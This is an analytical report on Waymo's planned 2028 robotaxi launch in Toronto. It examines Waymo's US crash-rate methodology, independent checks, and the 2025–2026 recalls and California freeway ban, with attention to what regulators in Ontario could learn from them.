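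Waymo aims to welcome its "first riders" in 2028, which may not mean opening to the public that year. In other cities it admitted selected riders first, sometimes months before everyone else. It could carry a few invited passengers in December 2028, open to the public the following summer, and still meet its target. McGrath's description of the target, "paid service starting in 2028", goes further than Waymo's own.

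The model of car that will carry those passengers is also uncertain. The first cars in Toronto are electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, according to *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (Vorano, 2026). Waymo says on its Toronto page that it is building a sixth generation of its driving system to handle a wider range of weather. If Waymo changes the car or its sensors before 2028, some evidence from the early tests will come from equipment it no longer uses.

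EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but Waymo's announcement does leave out the details it listed as missing. EconoTimes also noted that Waymo had not said which rules would govern a commercial service after the pilot regulation expires on 13 October 2027. Ontario has not yet written such rules.

### Element Fleet Management and the promised jobs

Waymo has chosen Element Fleet Management, a Toronto-based company that manages vehicles for other businesses, to look after its cars in the city. On 15 June 2026, Element Fleet Management (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to support Waymo's fleets, beginning in San Diego. The Toronto arrangement extends that partnership.

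Under the June agreement, Element manages the vehicles throughout their working lives, runs the charging and coordinates maintenance. Waymo runs the app and remains responsible for the driving system's validation and performance, according to RTTNews' *Element Fleet Management to partner with Waymo to advance autonomous mobility*. For Toronto, Waymo has promised "end-to-end fleet management" by Element but has not given a similar breakdown of duties.

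Maintenance affects safety too. Worn brakes lengthen any car's stopping distance, and a robotaxi also needs clean, correctly aligned sensors. If a mechanic missed a fault that led to a collision, investigators would have to examine Element's maintenance as well as Waymo's software. An injured person would have a simpler task in the driverless stage, because the claim would be against the car's owner, which should be Waymo during the pilot.

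Element has had little time to learn this work. Waymo began carrying public riders in San Diego only six weeks before the Toronto announcement, and Element cannot practise keeping sensors clear of snow and road salt there.

Waymo said that it, Element and other partners would "invest in hundreds of roles over time", including fleet maintenance, validation driving and customer service. The French version of the announcement is firmer and refers to creating hundreds of jobs. Neither version gives a deadline or the number of permanent jobs. EconoTimes noted that the companies had provided no total headcount or hiring timetable.

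Validation driving is the least likely of these jobs to last, because it involves sitting at the wheel during the stages before driverless service. Cleaning, charging and repair work would grow with the fleet. The promise covers only jobs that the service would add, so it does not address Chow's demand from April, which concerned people who already drive for a living.

The announcement also stressed Waymo's other Canadian ties. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board is a long-term investor in the company, and Magna is its manufacturing partner. Toronto's council opposed Magna's delivery robots in 2025, but Waymo's cars use Waymo's own driving software.

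### The first responses

The Canadian Press quoted no provincial or city official in its story on 16 October, but the approval was, in effect, the province's response. McGrath says the Ford government broadly favours automated vehicles, partly to support Ontario's auto industry, but is also very sensitive to angry motorists. The approval is consistent with the concern about jobs that Ford raised in April, since a test with an employee at the wheel takes no fares from taxi drivers.

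Canada's automated vehicle industry welcomed the news. Zeeshan Qadri, president of AUVSI Maple Canada, an association for companies that make or use uncrewed vehicles, told Vorano that "wherever they launched Waymo, it reduced the rate of accidents in that city". Qadri added that the cars' performance would have been a cause for concern three or four years earlier.

The claim about whole cities goes beyond Waymo's published analysis, which compares crashes involving its own cars with an estimate for human drivers. A much lower crash rate for Waymo's cars would barely change a city's total while the fleet is small. If they accounted for 1 percent of the driving and never crashed, and nothing else changed, the city would have about 1 percent fewer crashes, which is too small a change to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

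Uber also supported the expansion of automated vehicles. Laura Miller, Uber Canada's head of policy and communications, told Casaletto that human drivers and automated vehicles would operate "side by side". Uber works with more than 30 companies in the field, including Waabi, which the computer scientist Raquel Urtasun founded in Toronto. Rules that let Waymo operate in Ontario could let Uber's partners operate there too. Uber still depends on human drivers, so it would benefit commercially from the long period of coexistence it predicts.

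*Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that other technology groups were mostly favourable. The Toronto chapter of Build Canada, which had already urged the city to adopt self-driving cars early, welcomed the announcement. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry policy group, pointed to possible gains in jobs and economic growth. Waymo's own post included praise from Michelle McQuigge, chief executive of BALANCE for Blind Adults, for consulting the organisation early. Driverless cars could clearly help people who cannot drive, but Waymo selected the endorsements in its post.

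The main opposition on the day came from Technologists for Democracy, a grassroots group of tech workers and advocates. It had published an open letter in the spring about privacy, control of Canadian data, lost work and congestion. On 16 October it asked governments to pause Waymo's rollout and consult residents.

Toronto was to elect its mayor and council ten days later, on 26 October. The announcement left candidates little time to respond, and it seems to have played almost no part in the campaign. On 20 October, McGrath listed Waymo's arrival among the issues that had "conspicuously not been debated". Chow's April statement, made before the approval and the promise of jobs, was still the clearest position from the mayor's office. McGrath urged the city to start work on rules as soon as possible after the vote, before Waymo had enough customers to mobilise against the rules.

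## Waymo's crash record in the United States, 2020 to 2026

Any rules that Toronto or Ontario writes before 2028 will have to draw on Waymo's record in American cities, because the company has none for driverless cars in Canada. Its newest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million kilometres) through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries than its cars did over the same distance in those areas. In November, a week after California barred the cars from its freeways, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported this difference as an 82 percent reduction.

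| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

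Waymo publishes the counts in the last three rows. The counts in the first three are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. Waymo shows its intervals only as error bars on charts, so the intervals here are exact Poisson intervals for the number of Waymo crashes, with the estimate for human drivers held fixed. They account for chance variation in that number but not for errors in the human estimate. Most of the dispute is about that estimate.

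Luck cannot explain much of the difference. The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, but the reduction would still have exceeded 80 percent with nine. The ranges for pedestrians and cyclists are wider than the range for all injuries, but both are still far from zero.

Nearly half of the overall difference between expected and actual injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo expected 404 and its cars had 15. The cars did least well against expectations in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. These make up almost half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

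### How Waymo gets from crash reports to a percentage

Waymo bases its crash comparison on its driverless miles on ordinary streets. It excludes supervised testing, and it also excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them to compare.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Many of these crashes are trivial. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. People seldom call the police about minor damage, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that deployed an airbag or allegedly injured someone. It counts these regardless of fault, including when another driver hits a robotaxi at a red light. It classifies a crash as serious only if a police report lists an incapacitating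 injury or a death.

Waymo excludes reported crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked. Police databases also leave such vehicles out of their counts for human drivers.

The human benchmark comes from state police records and estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the types of road its cars use. It counts every vehicle in a crash. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are when compared with a single fleet.

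Robotaxis also spend much of their time in busy districts, where crash rates are higher for all drivers. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its miles driven there. For example, if people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, the benchmark for a fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 per million miles, even if the county average is only 3.

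Waymo also corrects its human-driver benchmarks for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100 in its any-injury benchmark. It does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which it has no estimate of underreporting. This probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those two categories.

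Based on police records weighted by area, human drivers would have had about 44 injury crashes involving cyclists over 271.3 million miles, and the correction raises that to 65. Waymo's cars had nine, which is 86 percent fewer. The correction accounts for only a small part of the estimated reductions, which without it would be about 80 percent for cyclist crashes and about 74 percent, rather than 82, for all injury crashes.

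### The studies behind the method

Waymo had very little driverless data when it first released crash figures in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). According to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, its cars had driven 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 without them by September 2020, with 47 contact events in all. Some of the collisions in Waymo's data were simulated, including the only one in which its car ran into the back of another vehicle. Waymo's researchers wrote that the mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but that detecting differences in rarer, more severe ones would take more driving.

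*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), an early peer-reviewed study, covered 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars through October 2023. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Those rates imply a reduction of 85 percent, though later papers quote the study's result as 80 percent. The rate of police-reported crashes of all kinds was 55 percent lower for Waymo than for human drivers.

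*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used a different benchmark, human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, who are a better match for a robotaxi because they drive the same kinds of trips. But Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state by then, and the clearest finding was about supervised testing, in which automated cars crashed about as often as human drivers.

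Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using liability insurance claims instead of police records. Claims give some indication of responsibility, which Waymo's crash counts do not, and they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated vehicles, reports that the follow-up found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims.

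By December 2024, Waymo's cars had driven enough miles to compare less common crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco, compared with 78 expected for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano's group, covers 56.7 million miles and separates eleven types of crash. The group found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99 percent, and statistically significant reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. No type of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars. Waymo's current figures use the same method and cover almost five times the distance.

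### A check by the insurers' research institute

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) replaced Waymo's correction for underreporting with a judgment about each crash. They removed duplicates from the federal reports for mid-2021 to 2024, which left 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles. They then excluded incidents that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving the vehicle. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

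Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as the reduction Waymo itself found.

The results agree less closely in individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds and 76 percent fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. Most of that gap comes from the human benchmark, which is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in Teoh's study and 6.71 in Waymo's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the difference between the benchmarks. Much of the rest is probably geographic, since Teoh's group included Oakland and the suburbs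 while Waymo weights the rate towards the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but the size of the reduction then depends heavily on the weighting.

This matters most for pedestrians and cyclists. Teoh's group found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected from human drivers, and three with cyclists, compared with two or three expected. The intervals are so wide that the cyclist result is compatible with anything from 62 percent fewer crashes than human drivers to more than three times as many. The sample is too small to confirm or contradict Waymo's newer figures.

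The estimated reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. In a rough calculation, applying the regional cyclist rate from the IIHS study to Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and correcting for unreported injuries, gives about 20 expected cyclist crashes instead of 65. Waymo's nine would then be a reduction of about 55 percent, with an interval from 15 to 80 percent. For pedestrians the reduction would be about 79 percent. This benchmark is unfavorable to Waymo because suburban drivers meet fewer cyclists than a robotaxi in central San Francisco does. Waymo's cars still have fewer crashes than expected, but the size of the reduction for cyclists is much less certain than the published 86 percent suggests.

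The IIHS study also provides some evidence against the concern that robotaxis brake so oddly that people drive into them. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice and were struck from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91 percent below that of human drivers, and their rate of being struck from behind was 40 percent below, although the 40 percent difference could be due to chance. If odd braking were a serious problem, Waymo's cars should be struck from behind more often than human drivers, and apparently they are not.

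### Criticism and replies

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo argues that federal law requires the crash reports, academic journals reviewed the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Teoh's group largely confirmed the overall result, but it also took the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it. Two of the group's three members had also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. However, Waymo's injury rate would match its human benchmark only if the company had driven fewer than 50 million miles and overstated the distance more than fivefold. That is hard to believe, because California's regulator also tracks the service's rides and miles.

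*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. If automated cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers'. The paper's results support Waymo's, but the mix cannot establish an overall crash rate, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix and still crash often.

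Missing police reports are a smaller concern. When Waymo cannot get a report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the serious category. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the number of serious crashes would double to six and the reduction would fall from 95 percent to about 90 percent.

A more fundamental objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this standard far too low, and Teoh's group likewise write that a lower crash rate than humans "does not mean" that a deployment is safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In the insurance study, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of cars from the 2018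 to 2021 model years. This comparison only partly answers the objection, because drivers of newer cars also include people who drink or look at their phones.

The average driver is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary trips, but a careful driver is a better one for deciding what a company should be allowed to put on the road. Waymo's injury rate is 18 percent of the human average, so a careful driver would need a rate less than a fifth of the average to match it.

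Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, so data from old miles may describe a system that no longer exists. Waymo responds that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them up would weaken the statistics. The first half of 2026 contributed 37 percent of the total. Waymo's updates at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles all reported an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. That figure would have changed if the newest software had been much worse, so its stability is decent evidence about the past two years of updates, but not about the next update.

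Crashes that a robotaxi causes without touching anyone are harder to account for. If a Waymo stops suddenly, a cyclist swerves around it and a van hits the cyclist, the crash is not in Waymo's total because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo argues that including such crashes would be unfair, because police records leave out human drivers who cause similar crashes and drive on. Leaving out both treats them equally, but the comparison is fair only if robotaxis and people cause these crashes equally often, which cannot be determined from the data. Cities could still learn something from counting the no-contact crashes in the federal reports, even without a human rate for comparison.

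Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 percent. That is a good reply to the claim that empty seats explain the result.

The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is a per-mile figure, so it does not account for the extra miles Waymo's cars drive without riders. In California in the third quarter of 2026, the cars drove almost two miles for every mile with a rider. At that ratio, someone who leaves a private car at home replaces each human-driven mile with almost two robotaxi miles, and the reduction shrinks to about 65 percent. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes.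 This understates Waymo's case, because at its published rates, each human-driven mile it replaces would have to bring more than four extra robotaxi miles before injury crashes increased.

### Why tests in Toronto cannot settle the question of deaths

Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries because it has not driven far enough for a separate result for deaths to be statistically meaningful. It has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent many deaths, but the simulations cover only crashes that people have already had, and leave out any new kinds that software might cause.

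Testing in Toronto would not fill the gap. As with serious crashes in Atlanta, the chance of driving *N* kilometres without a death is e to the power of −*rN*, where *r* is the true death rate per kilometre. That chance falls to 5 percent when *rN* reaches 3. So after *N* kilometres without a death, an analyst can rule out rates above 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence, but cannot rule out lower rates with the same confidence.

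Canada has had roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in recent years. Showing that a fleet does better would take 3 ÷ (5 per billion), or 600 million kilometres without a death (750 million if the rate is four per billion, 500 million if it is six). A Toronto test fleet of fifty cars, each driving 150 kilometres a day, would cover about 2.7 million kilometres a year and need about 220 years to reach 600 million. The national rate includes rural highways, so it is only a rough guide for city streets, but no reasonable adjustment would reduce the time needed to two years.

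Even Waymo's whole American record through June 2026, 437 million kilometres, is too short to show that its death rate is lower than Canada's. With no deaths, that distance would rule out only rates above about seven deaths per billion kilometres. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise the distance needed to show a lower rate than Canada's from 600 million to about 950 million kilometres. At its late November pace of about 9.7 million kilometres a week, the fleet would cover 600 million in roughly 14 months. There could therefore be enough American data for a first comparison of death rates before Waymo's target date for Toronto.

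Local tests can provide more evidence about injuries in general. Over 2.7 million kilometres, human drivers would have about six injury crashes at the American benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars would have about one at Waymo's rate. If Waymo drove as well in Toronto as in the United States, it would have a 90 percent chance of having two or fewer injury crashes in a year of driverless testing over that distance. Typical American drivers would have about a 5 percent chance. A bad result would be just as informative, and the province could act on it before Waymo sold any rides.

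### What carries over to Toronto

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does. Its cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in the five cities, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction therefore depends mostly on how often local drivers crash. If people in a city crashed as rarely as in Phoenix and Waymo crashed as often as in Los Angeles, its worst city, the reduction would be 56 percent. That would still be a large benefit, but no one can assume an 82 percent reduction in Toronto without measuring how often its drivers have injury crashes.

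Waymo's expansion so far gives some reason to expect similar performance in new cities. In Atlanta, the newest of the five cities, Waymo's cars had about seven injury crashes over 8.6 million miles, compared with 56 expected. The abilities behind the record, such as watching every direction at once and not running red lights, should be useful at any intersection. Quartz (2026) noted analysts' concern that the cars drive only on mapped city roads. This limits the comparison, but less so because Waymo is mapping Toronto too.

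Other parts of the record do not carry over to Toronto. None of the five cities gets much snow, and neither side of Waymo's comparison includes it. The figures do not cover expressways such as the Gardiner, and they may not apply to a new model of car or new sensors. There is less evidence on cyclists than on crashes in general, which matters in Toronto because cyclists are among the people most worried about the cars. Teoh's group warned that its results may not hold where Waymo has yet to operate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

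Toronto could measure the difference itself, but it would need police collision records with locations, estimates of how far people drive in each part of the city, and Waymo's collisions and kilometres for the same areas. Ontario's rules do not require anyone to publish Waymo's figures.

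## Recalls, service pauses and the California freeway ban, 2025 and 2026

Most of the failures that led regulators to act against Waymo in 2025 and 2026 injured nobody, so they barely affect the company's crash averages. Its cars drove past school buses that were loading children, slowed for floodwater but kept going, and entered freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. Waymo also excludes freeways from its comparison with human drivers, so a crash in one of those lanes would not have counted.

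Waymo filed five recalls over these failures with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the affected cars, so it can carry out a recall by sending them new software or limiting where they drive.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped for children | Waymo updated every car in November 2025; NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked |
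| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Waymo restricted the cars in April; it was still developing a final fix in May |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Waymo updated every car in June; more closed-lane incidents followed from October |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo has taken driverless cars off freeways and has no fix yet |
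| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to officers directing traffic | Waymo finished the update on 6 November |

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Ontario has a similar law. In the fall of 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Media reports prompted an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The reports included a video from Atlanta of a car going around a bus while children were getting off, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filings.

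In its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software began to treat some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on to make room. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and passed the bus before the stop arm had folded back.

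Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company sent a fix to all its driverless cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted more violations, listing 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, in a letter that NHTSA has published. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo refused, believing that its updated cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

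That could be true. Austin recorded thousands of such violations in the same school year, and officials told a local broadcaster that the vast majority involved human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped school bus, which the raw counts do not include.

The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a new one to find out why the recall had not stopped the violations.

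### The San Francisco power cut and the Santa Monica collision

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled on the streets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of the cars stopping at intersections during an outage, and others of cars breaking traffic laws or getting stuck at railway crossings.

Drivers in California are supposed to treat a dead traffic signal as an all-way stop, which requires watching other drivers to judge whose turn it is. A blackout gives every robotaxi in the district this problem at once, and if each car requests remote assistance, the requests can arrive faster than staff can answer them. Stopping is cautious for one car, but a row of stopped cars can block fire trucks and ambulances, which are busier during a blackout. Ontario requires a plan for emergency crews before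 driverless testing, and Toronto could ask Waymo to cover blackouts in it.

A month later, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The girl had minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

Waymo argued that its car had made the collision less severe, estimating that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h), considerably faster than its car did. That may be right about the braking, but the estimate assumes the human would have approached at the same speed as the car. A careful driver who expected children near a school might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating the approach too. Education Week reported that the agency is examining how the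 cars are meant to behave in school zones, especially at drop-off and pickup times, whether they keep to the speed limit, and what the car did after the impact.

Neither agency appears to have published its conclusions by the end of November. None of the five recalls concerns the Santa Monica collision or dead traffic signals.

### Flooded roads and freeway construction, spring 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's notice in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and continued. The error was therefore in how the software responded after it detected the water.

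The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at driving near floodwater. The recall covered the fifth generation of Waymo's system and the sixth, which is meant for a wider range of weather. In May, NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to supply a final remedy.

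The freeway problems began on 11 April, nine days before the flood, when a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into a planned construction zone. Five cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

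Waymo gave two causes in its notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Sometimes the software failed to recognize the construction zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so it treated the closed lane as the safer choice. The June update was meant to correct both errors and to slow a car whenever the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistance staff more ways to help cars that had driven into one.

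Waymo reported that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) dates the return to late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public riders.

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argued that Waymo's expansion was exposing unusual situations faster than its software could handle them. It also pointed out that freeway construction is common in the United States. The second point is more damaging. A company can reasonably miss a rare combination of events in testing, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 with software that could not reliably recognize cones and closure signs.

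### California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars were again involved in incidents in closed freeway lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

Two incidents in the Bay Area drew the most attention. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 reached a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. The car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front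 of the car to slow it down.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order, which became public on 17 November, restricted Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing but still allowed the cars on city streets. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the department, said that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Groveman added that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May.

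Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". There were eleven in less than six weeks, a small number for a fleet of more than 4,000 cars, but the failure rate depends on how many closures the cars met, which Waymo has not published. Eleven failures would be rare among thousands of closures but common among a few dozen.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. If each incident had the same independent chance *p* of ending in a collision, the chance of no collisions in all 11 would be (1 − *p*)¹¹, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 24 percent. The record is therefore compatible with a collision risk per incident anywhere from almost zero to nearly one in four. The people most exposed would be workers on foot beside fast traffic. The department had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

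Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Supervised testing on freeways continues.

The California order has no end date, and the department has given no timetable for deciding whether the cars may return to freeways. Before it decides, Waymo has to give it evidence that the cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. The recall it filed on 19 November only keeps the cars off freeways in the meantime.

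The other recall filed that day concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story. Waymo's software apparently did not reliably retain an officer's instruction when the officer was out of view. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt. The company finished correcting the fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

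The ban did not affect the Waymo cars seen in Toronto that month, which had human drivers. Ontario's Registrar of Motor Vehicles could probably impose a similar limit as a condition of Waymo's approval. But California acted on incidents without collisions, and Ontario's 10-day reporting rule covers only collisions. If a driverless Waymo entered a closed lane on an Ontario highway and hit nothing, the Registrar might first hear about it from the police or a video.

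### One fault in thousands of cars

Human drivers make these mistakes too, but usually independently of one another. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, which changes the risk even when the average number of errors is the same.

Suppose 1,000 people drive up to a confusing lane closure, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering it by mistake. On average, one will. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more will enter it is about 0.4 percent. Now suppose 1,000 cars share software that misreads one closure in 1,000, and every car reacts identically. The average is still one mistaken car per closure, but all 1,000 cars make the mistake at the same closure and none makes it at the other 999.

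Real fleets fall between these extremes, because the traffic, the light and the car's position differ from one approach to the next. Waymo's incidents still came in clusters, with five cars in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three at the closure near Burlingame. The average crash rate can be the same whether errors are spread evenly over time or occur in clusters. The difference matters to a city because its emergency services can deal with one stalled car more easily than with fifty in the same hour.

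Waymo can fix a shared fault across its whole fleet, which is a real advantage because nobody can correct every human driver at once. It corrected all its driverless cars, in Austin and elsewhere, within 18 days of deciding to, and it restricted the whole fleet on the day of the flood incident. But the same updates can also spread faults. Waymo's cars already had features for keeping out of the way of buses before August 2025, and a new release sent to the whole fleet caused those features to make cars pass stopped school buses.

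The school bus case is also the best test of whether the software update works, because schools recorded violations before and after it. The Austin district complained of five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the software was in place. Those five may have involved cars without the update, because Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November. After that, the district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, and two more on 12 and 14 January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the district's total at 24 by mid-January.

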